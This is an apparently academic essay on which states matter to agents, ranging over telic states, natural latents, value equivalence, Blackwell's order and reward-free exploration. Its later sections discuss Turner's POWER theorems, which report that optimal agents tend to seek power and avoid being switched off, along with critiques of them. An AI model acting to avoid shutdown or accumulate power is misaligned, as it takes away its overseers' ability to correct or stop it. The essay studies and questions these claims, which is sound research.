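A telic state is a class of ways things could go, whereas a state in a Markov decision process describes one moment. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, give the example of someone planning a walk to the park with six possible routes. If she only wants to reach the park, the six routes form a single telic state. If she also wants a coffee on the way, they form two telic states, one containing the routes that pass her favourite café and the other containing the rest. The idea comes from Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who held that people count different objects as cups because they serve the same purpose, not because the objects themselves are similar.

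On this account, an agent with no preferences would regard all distributions as equivalent, so it would have only one telic state and nothing to rank it against. Setting every reward to zero made the door and L2 tie, whereas this agent would be unable to tell them apart.

The 2023 paper applies the framework to rats that smelled an odour and then poked their noses into one of two wells for sugar water. The wells differed in how much liquid they delivered or how soon. The researchers described a rat's goal with three weights, for larger amounts, for shorter delays and for the right-hand well, and fitted these weights to each animal's choices. Compared with simulated animals that chose at random, the rats had larger weights for amount and delay but not for side. This is good evidence that the rats wanted more liquid and wanted it sooner. The comparison doesn't test whether they divided their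 experience into telic states, because a rat with an ordinary map of the apparatus and the same preferences could have made the same choices.

The definition also assumes a fixed set of observations and actions. Amir and colleagues acknowledge that this shifts the burden of explanation from states to observations and actions, and they suggest that goals might explain these as well. But the walker who starts to want coffee can regroup her routes only if she could already tell which of them pass the café. If all her distinctions came from her old goal, she would have no basis for regrouping the routes. An agent whose goals can change seems to need some distinctions that its current goal doesn't require.

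Amir and colleagues note that an agent can't use its values to choose its goals if the goals determine the values, and that adding preferences about preferences starts a regress. They try to avoid these problems by judging a goal partly by the telic states it produces. For example, a chess player in the opening gets little guidance from the goal of checkmate, because she can't plan that far ahead, and would do better to aim at controlling the centre. They propose testing whether the agent can get from its usual way of acting to every telic state through a series of small changes in behaviour. They think this property would be desirable whatever the goal. If so, even a theory that builds states out of goals relies on a standard that doesn't come from any particular goal.

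### Whether some properties are natural

One reply to Watanabe's ugly duckling theorem is that most of the properties it counts aren't genuine. The philosopher David Armstrong held that "red" and "square" may be real features of the world but "red or square" and "not red" are not. If only genuine properties count, some pairs of objects might share more properties than others.

Blumson shows that this is harder than it sounds. A mild restriction admits only properties that something actually has. In the two rooms, this removes only the empty set, leaving 127 properties, and any two places still share 32 of them. A severe restriction admits only the most specific properties, such as being at L1. This leaves seven properties, and no two places share any.

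Armstrong's view falls between these extremes, because he accepts "and" but rejects "or" and "not". It fails because it implies that each thing has only one property and that no two different things have anything in common. Suppose a tile is red and square, and both are real properties. Then "red and square" is a real property too. But "red" is logically equivalent to "red, or red and square", which joins two properties with "or". Armstrong can avoid this forbidden combination only if "red" and "red and square" are the same property. The same argument applies to "square", so all three are the same property.

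David Lewis looked to physics for the most natural properties, such as mass and charge. These properties are plausibly real regardless of what anyone wants, but they are seldom the respects in which ordinary objects, such as two chairs, resemble one another.

Blumson's own solution is to keep all the properties and give them different weights, which should obey certain rules. For example, joining properties with "or" should never increase their weight, and "red or orange" can have more weight than "yellow or purple" because red and orange things look alike. He leaves open whether the weights measure objective naturalness, as Lewis thought, or importance to people, as Goodman did. The rules also leave most of the weights open, so "at D" can weigh more than "at L2" or the same.

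### Natural latents

John Wentworth, who raised the problem of the ghosts in his comment on Turner's post, looks for natural categories in statistics instead of metaphysics. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that many distant parts of a system carry the same summary information, so very different learners will arrive at the same concepts. The standard example is the temperature of a gas. Someone can work it out by measuring the molecules in any one corner of a tank, but those measurements reveal hardly anything else about the molecules in another corner.

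Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, make this precise. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain its observations but doesn't observe directly. Let X₁ and X₂ be two observations, such as the details of two distant chunks of gas. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once we know Λ, X₁ reveals nothing more about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
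- Redundancy: we can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone. In symbols, H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0, where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits.

Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, make identical predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different latents. Alice's latent is natural, and Bob's merely satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Bob's latent must determine Alice's. X₁ and X₂ are independent given Bob's latent, so his latent must contain all the information they share. Alice's latent is part of that shared information because it can be determined from either observation alone.

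Conversely, Alice's latent is guaranteed to be recoverable from any latent Bob might use only if it is a natural latent. Bob could choose X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, because each trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's latent must therefore be recoverable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. Versions of both results hold when the conditions are only approximately true, as is usually the case in practice.

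The two rooms have an exact natural latent if the door is locked. Let X₁ be the agent's place now and X₂ its place one step later, and suppose it wanders at random within the room it started in. Either observation reveals the room. Given the room, the next place is equally likely to be any of the room's three places, wherever the agent is now. "Which room" is therefore a natural latent, and we can find it without a reward. With the door unlocked, an agent in the left room moves into the doorway on about one step in ten, so the latent is only approximate, and over long periods it no longer holds even approximately.

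This answers the ugly duckling theorem. The statistics of movement give {L1, L2, L3} an advantage over {L2, D, R3} that counting does not, and any agent that predicts the movements correctly can find the same division.

However, the guarantee holds only if Alice and Bob agree on how to split the world into X₁ and X₂, and the split affects the result. The lamp's colour is useless for linking one moment to the next, so it isn't part of any natural latent over time. But if two cameras photograph the lamp at the same moment, each picture reveals the colour, so the colour is a natural latent over the pair of pictures. Some systems have no natural latent, even an approximate one. The theorem also covers only what Bob *could* work out from his latent. If his latent is X₁ itself, he could work out Alice's concept from it, but it also contains a great deal of detail that she ignores.

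### Evidence that learners converge

Whether real learners end up with the same concepts is an empirical question. Wentworth and Lorell think they mostly do. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings before they heard the word. Researchers have also found recognisable concepts inside neural networks, and have merged parts of separately trained networks.

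Much of the recent debate is about the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as neural networks become more capable, their internal representations approach a single shared model of reality, even if some networks learn from images and others from text. In May 2026, *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* described the evidence for convergence as "already overwhelming", but noted that researchers still disagree about what the networks are converging to.

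The strength of the evidence depends on how one measures similarity. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that making networks deeper or wider can raise their similarity scores even if their representations haven't become more alike. They corrected for this with a permutation test, which shuffles the data to remove any real correspondence and so estimates how high a score would be by chance. The correction removed most of the apparent convergence in global measures, which compare the whole arrangement of the data at once. Similarity in local neighbourhoods survived, even between image and text networks. The networks tended to place the same items close to a given item, but not at the same distances. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

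*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that the measures that kept their trend differ from those that lost it in what they compare as well as in scale, so the results don't yet show that convergence is purely local.

Even the weaker claim counts against the idea that similarity is arbitrary. If similarity were arbitrary, we would not expect two networks with different training to give an item the same neighbours. But the match may come partly from people's choices about what to photograph and write about, rather than entirely from the world.

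Grounded world models would provide a cleaner test, but there has been the least research on them here. In August 2026, *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* still described convergence in models that predict the effects of actions as "largely unexplored", and set out to investigate it.

### Natural concepts and important states

Suppose the evidence eventually favours natural abstractions, and every competent learner discovers temperature. They will all then have a scale on which to place a tank of gas, but the scale alone doesn't make 400 degrees more worthy of attention than 20. That depends on what the heat would do and whether it would matter, perhaps because the tank might burst with people nearby.

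In the two-room example, the natural concept is "room", which applies equally to the left and right rooms. It fits the door, D, worst, because an agent there is in neither room. If a learner compressed its experience into "left" and "right", D would be an awkward exception, although most people would pick it out as the special place.

Redundancy may even be a poor guide to what a limited agent should remember. If many parts of the world carry the same information, an agent that forgets it can recover it from any of them. A safe's combination written on a single slip of paper has no such redundancy, so it is very far from a natural latent, but losing the slip could matter a great deal to someone who needs what is in the safe.

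## What matters for one task, for several and for all of them

Losing the slip of paper with a safe's combination matters to someone who wants to open the safe and can't without it. When an agent has one task, we can measure this kind of importance by how much reward depends on what the agent does next. It is less clear how the measure changes when the agent has several tasks, or could be given any task.

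### The gap between the best and the worst action

The calculation needs a value for each action as well as for each state. The action value Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. The importance of the state is then the difference between its best and its worst action:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

*Teaching on a Budget* (Torrey and Taylor, 2013) used this formula to decide when one program should advise another. The teacher had mastered a game such as Pac-Man and could suggest only a fixed number of moves to a beginner, so it saved its advice for states where the gap was large. Advice is wasted in a state where every action has the same value.

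In the two rooms, suppose that reaching L1 ends the episode with a reward of 1, all other rewards are zero, and γ is 0.9. From L3, going straight to L1 is worth 1. Going to D is worth only 0.81, because the agent has to come back and gets its reward two steps late. The gap at L3 is therefore 0.19. Here are the gaps for this task and for the same task with the goal at R2:

| Place | Goal at L1 | Goal at R2 |
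|---|---|---|
| L1 | episode over | 0.073 |
| L2 | 0.10 | 0.073 |
| L3 | 0.19 | 0.154 |
| D | 0.171 | 0.171 |
| R1 | 0.154 | 0.19 |
| R2 | 0.073 | episode over |
| R3 | 0.073 | 0.10 |

Moving the goal gives a mirror image of the first ranking, with the door second both times. The door ranks lower in the earlier bet on the lamp, where staying at L1 wins or loses a point depending on the lamp's colour. If the bet never ends, the largest gaps are at L1, 1.31 when the lamp is green and 0.69 when it is red, followed by 0.59 at L3 and 0.53 at the door.

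Constant rewards give every state the same value, and so make every gap zero, only if the episode never ends. In Mountain Car, one of Torrey and Taylor's test problems, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, and it loses a point at every step until it reaches the top. The reward is constant, but the rule for ending the episode implicitly sets the task of reaching the top. Good actions end the losses sooner, so the gaps aren't zero.

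### What the gap measures

Even for a fixed task, there are other reasonable formulas for a state's importance. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) lists several, including the best action value minus the average. *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return* (2020) uses the variance of the action values, treating every action as equally likely. It describes this definition as independent of any given set of tasks, which presumably means that the same formula works for any task, since the returns still come from a reward.

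These formulas rank the door (D) differently. With the goal at L1, and counting each available move once, D comes second by best minus worst, third by best minus average and first by variance. If we gave the agent a spare button at D that also made it stay where it was, D would drop from first to third by variance, even though the rooms and the goal would be the same. Duplicate buttons don't affect best minus worst, but terrible ones do, so a self-destruct button that worked everywhere would make every state look important.

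The gap also tends to be largest at the last step before a reward. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that in a small version of Pac-Man, the gap picked out states where the player was right next to food. Eating the food there is much better than walking away, but hardly anyone would need advice to do it. L3 comes first in the two rooms because it is also right next to the goal, where discounting has not yet shrunk the gap.

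A variable can greatly affect the reward without affecting the gap. In an example from *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the reward is 100 × S₂ + a × S₁, where S₁, S₂ and the action a all lie between −1 and 1. S₂ can change the reward by as much as 200, but the agent can't do anything about it. The best action depends only on whether S₁ is positive or negative, and the gap is 2|S₁| whatever S₂ is. Williams's comet is like S₂ because nobody can deflect it. The gap therefore measures something closer to what he called deliberative priority than to importance.

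That may be the right thing to measure when training an agent. In *CARL*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied a language model that answers questions by searching the web. They took 294 states from its work on 70 questions, resampled the action in each, and let the agent finish as usual. In more than half of the states, the choice of action had almost no effect on the final reward. In about a tenth, the reward varied widely, with a standard deviation above 0.4. Training only on actions from the critical states gave more accurate answers than the standard method and used 72% fewer actions.

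Resampling takes a lot of computation, so Shen and colleagues identified critical states by how undecided the agent was between actions. On average, the agent was more undecided in critical states. This shortcut doesn't use the reward, but it still depends on a task, because the agent was undecided about how to answer a question. An agent with no aim would have no reason to prefer any action in any state, so its indecision wouldn't single out any state.

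### Models that are right about enough

A world model has to support many choices, and it can be wrong about anything that doesn't affect them. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly how wrong it can be. They start from the Bellman update, a standard step in planning. The planner begins with a guess v(s) at the value of each state. It then replaces each guess with the expected immediate reward plus the discounted guess for the next state:

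T_π v(s) = E[r(s, A) + γ v(S′)]

Here the policy π chooses the action A, and S′ is the state that follows. Repeating the update brings the guesses closer and closer to the true value function of π. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions v if they give the same update for every policy and function in those sets.

For example, let v be 1 at L1 and 0 elsewhere. If the rewards are known, the update uses only the model's probability of landing on L1. A model that wrongly predicts that an agent heading for the door from R1 will land on R3 still passes, because neither R3 nor the correct destination is L1. The model fails if we add a second function that is 1 at D and 0 elsewhere.

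Adding policies or functions can rule out more models but never brings back one already ruled out, and the true model always remains if the agent can represent it. Grimm and colleagues prove that once the sets cover all policies and all functions, only the true model is left, or no model at all if the agent can't represent the true one.

They also give a limit on how much freedom remains along the way. Suppose there are m independent policies and k independent functions, where independent means roughly that none is a combination of the others. With |S| states and |A| actions, the number of dimensions in which an acceptable model can still vary is at most

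|S| (|S||A| − mk)

The two rooms without the lamp have seven states. L3 and R1 offer four moves each, so we can give the agent four buttons and let the fourth do nothing in the other states. We can take one policy for each button, which always presses that button, so m = 4. The bound for k functions is then 7 × (28 − 4k), or 196 − 28k. Each new function gives one equation for each of the 28 combinations of a state and a button, so the bound falls by 28 every time and reaches zero at seven functions.

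This is only an upper limit. The chances of landing on the seven places must add up to 1, so the model starts with only 168 free dimensions, and six functions like the two above are enough to determine the model. With the lamp included, the bound reaches zero after fourteen functions, some of which must give red and green different values. Once we include every function, the model has to be as accurate about the lamp as about the door.

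### From every function to every task

A function isn't yet a task, so it takes one more step to show that a model has to be perfect to serve every task. Choose a policy, and let P be the table of true transition probabilities under it. The value function for a reward r satisfies

v = r + γPv

If a model with a table P̃ in place of P gives the same v for the same r, then P̃v must equal Pv. Suppose this holds for every reward r. Every function v is the value function of some task, the one with reward r = v − γPv, so P̃v equals Pv for every v, and the two tables are the same. Repeating this for each button fixes the whole model. A model that gives the right values for every task therefore can't leave out any distinction between states.

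A single task is far less demanding. In *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), Grimm, Barreto and colleagues require only that a model give each policy its correct value under one reward function. Many different models usually meet this requirement, even when it covers all policies, and a plan that is optimal in any of them is also optimal in the real environment. The researchers prove that a feature with no effect on value can behave in any way in the model. For instance, a model in which the lamp is always red is good enough when the goal is at L1, but it would fail if the task were to bet on the lamp.

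Ignoring irrelevant details helps most when a model is small. Grimm and colleagues compared value-equivalent models with models trained in the ordinary way to predict accurately, using three simple environments, including a grid of four connected rooms. The value-equivalent models generally led to better behaviour, especially when the researchers restricted the models' capacity.

DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero works in a similar way. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), its training has no separate target for the next state, only for reward, value and policy. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) proves that the usual training objectives of this kind are uncalibrated for models that include randomness, so minimising them need not lead to the correct model.

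The result about every task shows that each distinction makes a difference to some task, even if only a strange one, but it doesn't show that all distinctions are equally important. The model has to include both a distinction that a thousand ordinary tasks depend on and one that only a single contrived task depends on. To rank them, we would need to count or weight the tasks.

### What a capable agent must have learned

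*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a result in the opposite direction, that an agent able to achieve enough different goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment. The proof shows how to extract the model from the agent's choices alone.

Suppose we want to find out how likely a red lamp is to turn green when the agent stays at L1. We give the agent a long goal that it can achieve in two ways, and its first move commits it to one of them. If it presses the first button, it must make a hundred such stays, and the lamp must turn green on at most 40 of them. If it presses the second button, the lamp must turn green on more than 40. A competent agent will press the second button because that option is far more likely to succeed. We then raise the threshold and repeat the test. The agent switches to the first button at a threshold of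 around 50, so we can infer that the probability is about a half.

Let n be the largest number of steps in a goal that the agent can handle, and let δ be its failure rate, so that it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. The error in each estimated probability P is then at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For the lamp, P is 1/2. We can estimate it to within 0.1 from an agent that does at least half as well as possible on goals of 101 steps, and to within 0.01 if the goals have 10,001 steps. If we leave out the lamp, every probability in the two rooms is 0 or 1, so the bound is zero and we can recover the map exactly.

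The theorem assumes a finite environment with fixed rules, at least two actions, and a route from every state to every other. The agent sees the complete state and doesn't choose at random. It also has to plan ahead, because Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that cares only about the next step can be perfect at its goals without revealing anything about the transition probabilities.

In a test on a random environment with 20 states and five actions, the extraction method recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which made the guarantee useless. The error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

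*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act at random or see only part of the state. It also shows that goals with two alternatives are enough for agents that don't act at random. But the goals still refer to the true state, so an agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, the theorem fails. For example, if every state looks the same, an agent can be perfect at such goals and know nothing about the world. In the two rooms, this could affect what the agent has to learn about the lamp, which it sees only from L1.

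None of this ranks states by importance. We can extract the lamp's probabilities because the agent is good at goals about the lamp. If it were good only at getting from place to place, we couldn't use the proof to learn anything about the colour. The theorem also allows imperfect agents to miss very rare transitions, since the error can be large compared with a tiny probability. This allowance depends on how rare a transition is, so it could include an important one, such as a fire.

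### Signals that help with every decision

The statistician David Blackwell found a ranking that holds for every task, though it ranks sources of information, or signals, rather than states. A signal is an observation whose probabilities depend on the state of the world, such as a camera picture of the lamp. One signal is a *garbled* copy of another if we can produce it from the other by adding noise or removing detail, without looking at the world again.

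Suppose one camera reports the lamp's colour correctly 90% of the time and another 80% of the time. We can imitate the worse camera by reversing one in eight of the better camera's reports at random, because 0.9 × 7/8 + 0.1 × 1/8 = 0.8. The worse camera's reports are therefore equivalent to a garbled copy of the better camera's.

Blackwell's theorem, as *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) states it, is that these two conditions are equivalent:

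- For every decision, someone who uses signal P well can expect to do at least as well as with signal Q.
- Q is a garbled copy of P.

A garbled copy can't be better, because anyone who has P can garble it themselves and then do whatever they would have done with Q. Blackwell proved this half in general in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), but proved the converse only for two possible states of the world. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), he proved the converse without that restriction and credited Sherman and Stein with earlier proofs for experiments with finitely many outcomes.

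The proof of the converse is geometric. Each way of responding to P gives a list of how often each action follows each state. With finitely many states and messages, these lists form a convex set, which has no dents or holes. If Q isn't a garbled copy of P, then the list for taking the action that Q's message names lies outside the set, so a flat surface can separate it from the set. The slope of that surface gives a payoff for each action in each state, and with those payoffs Q is strictly better than P.

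In the two rooms, one signal reveals whether the agent is in the left room, in the right room or at the door, and another reveals the lamp's colour. If all fourteen states are equally likely and the decision is to guess where the agent is among those three options, the room signal raises the chance of a correct guess from 3/7 to 1, and the colour signal doesn't help. If the decision is instead to guess the colour, the colour signal raises the chance from 1/2 to 1, and the room signal doesn't help. Neither signal is a garbled copy of the other, so their ranking depends on the decision.

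A signal's usefulness for a task doesn't depend only on how many bits it carries. The room signal carries about 1.45 bits and the colour signal exactly 1, but the room signal's higher count doesn't help someone betting on the colour. The textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives an example in which extra information has no value. A signal that is right three times out of four lets someone guess between two equally likely states with 75% accuracy. A second, independent reading doesn't improve the accuracy, because the two readings cancel out when they disagree.

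*Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) shows that one signal can carry at least as much information as another, however likely the different states are, and still be worse for some decision.

### What remains unranked

Blackwell's order settles some questions without a task. Knowing the agent's exact place is at least as useful as knowing its room, whatever the decision, because we can work out the room from the place. If the agent can keep only one of the two cameras, it should keep the better one. It may still gain from both, since a worse camera that makes independent mistakes can add information to a better one.

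But the order doesn't determine whether D deserves more attention than L2. We can't produce the signal "is the agent at D?" from the signal "is the agent at L2?", or the reverse, because a "no" to either question leaves the other open. For each signal, some decision makes it more useful than the other. The same is true of any two of the seven places, so no place outranks another. Watanabe's theorem gave a similar tie by counting properties, while this one comes from allowing every decision.

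Restricting the decisions makes it possible to rank some pairs of signals that Blackwell's order cannot. *Weighted Garbling* (2024) calls Blackwell's order "quite demanding" and proposes a looser one. *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* (2024) describes another, the Lehmann order, which covers only decisions where states and actions run from low to high and higher actions suit higher states better. It ranks more pairs because one signal has to be at least as useful as the other in fewer decisions.

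We could do the same in the two rooms by allowing only decisions whose payoffs depend on place. The lamp's colour would then be worthless, and the room signal would rank above it. D and L2 would still be tied, because some of the allowed decisions would depend on D and others on L2. An agent without enough memory to keep everything that some decision might need has to treat some decisions as more likely or more important than others.

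## States that matter to agents in general

An agent that can't remember everything could start by dropping the states that would have little effect on any task. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin et al., 2020) identifies these states for an agent that explores before it learns its reward function. The agent can't collect more data after that, so its exploration has to prepare it for every possible reward.

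### States an agent can reach

Jin and colleagues call a state δ-significant at step h if some policy reaches it at that step with probability at least δ. In one of their examples, even the best policy for reaching a certain state succeeds only once in a million attempts. If δ is 1 in 100,000, that state is insignificant, and the agent doesn't need to learn what happens there.

To see why ignoring such states costs little, suppose that an episode lasts H steps, that there are S states, and that the reward at each step is between 0 and 1. A mistake about an insignificant state can change the reward for the rest of the episode by at most H. At any one step, the chance of being in an insignificant state is at most Sδ, so mistakes at that step can change the calculated value of a policy by at most HSδ. Adding up all H steps gives

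error ≤ H²Sδ

Jin and colleagues set δ to ε/(2SH²), where ε is the loss of reward they will accept, so the ignored states contribute an error of at most ε/2. For the two rooms, with seven places (S = 7), ten steps (H = 10) and ε = 0.1, δ is 1 in 14,000.

This argument depends on the limit on rewards. Suppose a fire breaks out in one episode in a million, whatever the agent does. If the agent can lose at most ten points in a fire, it loses at most 0.00001 points per episode on average and can safely ignore the risk. If it loses ten million points by dying in the fire, the average loss is ten points per episode, and ignoring the risk would be a serious mistake.

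In the two rooms, an agent that starts at L2 and has two steps can reach L1, L3 and D, but not R1, R2 or R3, so the right room is insignificant. If the agent starts at R2, the left room is insignificant instead. With four or more steps, every place is significant from any starting point. Moves always succeed, so the best chance of reaching a place is either 0 or 1, and changing the threshold doesn't help rank the places.

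The test also doesn't depend on whether the agent can influence the event. Williams's comet will arrive whatever anyone does, so its arrival has the highest possible significance. A red lamp that has a probability of one half under every policy also passes any threshold up to one half. Significance is therefore more useful for identifying what an agent can ignore than for identifying what deserves its attention.

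### The price of being ready for any reward

Jin and colleagues' exploration method creates its own rewards. For each state and step, it sets a task that gives a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise. The best policy for this task is the one most likely to reach the state then. The agent learns a set of policies for each task, collects data by following policies drawn at random from all the sets, and estimates the transition probabilities from the data. It can then plan for whatever reward it is later given. "Reward-free" means that the agent needs no outside reward to explore.

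With A actions, this takes about H⁵S²A/ε² episodes, leaving out constants, logarithms and smaller terms. Jin and colleagues prove that any method needs at least about H²S²A/ε². An agent that knows its reward in advance needs only about H²SA/ε², so not knowing the reward multiplies the number of episodes needed by S. With one known reward, the agent only needs to estimate the average value of what follows each action. If any reward is possible, it must estimate the probability of each next state separately, for the same reason that a model has to be perfect to give the right values for every task.

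*Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) raises the lower limit to about H³S²A/ε² episodes for environments whose rules can change from step to step. An algorithm from 2021 already achieves this, so the limit is tight. The paper also shows that agents need only about H³SA/ε² episodes if they know their reward will come from a fairly small set of candidates, which again saves a factor of S. That factor is seven in the two rooms but could be millions in a realistic environment, so even a rough idea of which tasks might come up can greatly reduce the exploration an agent needs.

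### Big deals for almost anyone

Knowing which states an agent can reach doesn't tell us which ones it would want to reach or avoid. Turner's idea of objective impact takes wants into account without assuming particular goals. *Reframing Impact* illustrates it with an asteroid strike, whose impact is objective only in the sense that it doesn't depend on the victims' goals. Location still matters, since pebble hoarders on a distant planet wouldn't mind an asteroid hitting Earth. Finding $100 also has some objective impact, more than finding a voucher for a single shop, because money is useful for many purposes.

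An agent that considers every outcome equally good is an exception, because it has nothing to lose even if the asteroid is about to land on it. Turner sets such agents aside as contrived and points out that they wouldn't do much anyway. This is reasonable for someone trying to build safe AI, but it means that objective impact presupposes an agent that prefers some outcomes to others.

The formal version comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They start from a distribution of reward functions, ask how well a perfect agent could do from a given state under each one, and take the average. They call the result POWER:

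POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

Here R is a reward function drawn at random, V\*(s) is the highest value achievable from state s under R, and E is the average over the draws. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that reward. The factor in front turns a discounted total into an average reward per step.

Suppose each place in the two rooms gets an independent random reward, equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The best of n such rewards averages n/(n + 1). A very short-sighted agent cares only about its next place. It has four to choose from at L3 or R1, for an average best reward of 4/5, and three everywhere else, for an average of 3/4. A very patient agent can go to the best of all seven places and stay there, so its POWER approaches 7/8 wherever it starts.

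The door (D) has the highest value just before the values become equal. A patient agent loses some reward at every place it passes through on its way to its favourite place. The best reward averages 7/8 and the others average half of that, so the agent loses about 7/16 per place. It passes through an average of 4/7 places if it starts from D, 5/7 from L3 and 9/7 from L2. Multiplying these numbers by 7/16 gives the last column of the table.

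| Place | POWER for γ near 0 | POWER for γ near 1 |
|---|---|---|
| D | 0.75 | 7/8 − 0.25(1 − γ) |
| L3, R1 | 0.80 | 7/8 − 0.3125(1 − γ) |
| L1, L2, R2, R3 | 0.75 | 7/8 − 0.5625(1 − γ) |

This is the first measure based on a range of tasks to rank the door above L2, but the difference is small, about 0.003 at γ = 0.99. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in a single step either way, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ. For patient agents, large differences in POWER therefore come from steps they can't undo. For example, a trap that held the agent in one place forever would have a POWER of only 1/2.

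### From good positions to important events

Like the value function, POWER ranks states from bad to good. The trap has the lowest POWER in the building, yet an agent should pay close attention to it. We therefore have to measure importance by how much an event raises or lowers POWER, which is also closer to Turner's original idea of impact.

If someone bricks up the doorway, a patient agent in the left room can reach three places instead of seven, and its POWER falls by 1/8, from 7/8 to 3/4. If L2 disappears while the agent is somewhere else, six places remain and POWER falls by only 1/56, from 7/8 to 6/7. The door is therefore seven times as important as L2.

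Losing L3 can be worse than losing the door. If L3 disappeared, an agent at L1 would have only two places left, and its POWER would fall to 2/3. An agent in the right room would still have four places, and its POWER would fall only to 4/5. The effect of the loss depends on where the agent is, as the effect of the asteroid does.

### What the average takes for granted

Calculating POWER requires a distribution of rewards, and a different distribution can reverse the ranking of states. Turner and colleagues point out that if the only possible reward is for being switched off, the state with the most POWER is the one in which the agent is off.

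One response is to choose a distribution that doesn't favour any state. Independent uniform rewards have this property because swapping the labels of two states leaves the distribution unchanged, so any difference in POWER must come from the transitions. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, treats this symmetry as part of being ignorant about an agent's goals. Tarsney also requires that the distribution not rule out any range of preferences in advance, and that it give zero probability to the agent valuing all outcomes equally, because a system without preferences, on Tarsney's view, hardly counts as an agent.

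Turner and colleagues go further and look for comparisons that hold for most relabellings of any reward distribution. They reassign the distribution's rewards to the states in every possible way and count how many of the resulting versions give each of two states more POWER. They prove that a state's count is at least as high as the other's if its options include a copy of the other state's options after some states are renamed. Being switched off usually has a lower count than staying on, because it leaves only one option.

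The theorem doesn't settle the vote between D and L2. A direct trip from L2 to R2 visits three places on the way, and no trip from D can visit three places and then end at another new one. So swapping names can't fit L2's options inside D's. It can't fit D's options inside L2's either, because an agent at D can set off towards either of two rooms.

Symmetry between states also depends on what counts as a state. Suppose we leave the building unchanged but describe L2 as two states, one for each half, with the halves next to each other and to L1 and L3. A short-sighted agent in either half now has four options, so POWER there rises from 0.75 to 0.8, while POWER at D stays at 0.75.

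Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses the same weakness against the argument that most agents would resist being switched off. He replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. In each state, the agent might do something like count sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that agents will tend to go there.

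This conclusion implies an easy way to keep agents out of trouble. The obvious reply is that a sensible agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same and value them alike. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but it also undermines the original argument, because we could no longer infer much about an agent's choices from the number of states. To decide how many states there are, we would first have to know which differences agents care about.

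The ranking also depends on whether rewards attach to states or to whole histories. Suppose an agent assigns an independent random value to each possible sequence of places. With two moves left, it has 13 sequences to choose from at L3, 11 at D and 10 at L2, so L3 ranks first. If histories also include the buttons the agent pressed, and every place has four buttons, the agent has 16 sequences to choose from everywhere and all seven places tie. Tarsney avoids relying on rewards for individual states by letting an agent have any preferences over final outcomes.

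POWER assumes that the agent always makes the best possible choice. Turner and colleagues note that there is a policy for picking the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say that you have the power to win. They suggest using the best policy the agent knows for each reward instead. A state with two easily found exits can then score higher than one with three exits if two of the three are almost impossible to find.

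### Whether most possible goals tell us about real ones

Most critics of this work have asked whether it predicts what AI systems will do. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), the follow-up to the 2019 paper, strengthens one of its results. One example is a small environment with four states where an agent can stay forever, one of which is being switched off. The original theorem showed that avoiding the "off" state was best for at least half the relabellings of any reward function, and the new theorem raises this to at least three-quarters. In Pac-Man, which has far more ways to stay alive, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best to die at once.

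Turner now says that he was wrong to defend reasoning about optimal policies, and that ignoring a critic on this point made his work much less useful. He once took for granted that a reward function specifies what a trained system wants, but he now rejects this idea and sees rewards as signals that change the system during training. He still thinks the theorems show something interesting, for example about systems that have a utility function inside them.

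These are good reasons not to use the theorems to forecast how trained systems behave. They are weaker objections to POWER as a measure of importance, because POWER concerns what an agent with a given goal could achieve and doesn't require that training produce such agents.

Thorstad's other objection is more relevant here. He prefers helping an old lady across the street to robbing her. Swapping the values he gives these outcomes produces someone who prefers robbery, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have been that person. If we add blackmail and murder to the list, most swaps favour a crime, but he is no more likely to commit one. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some swaps may be more likely than others in practice.

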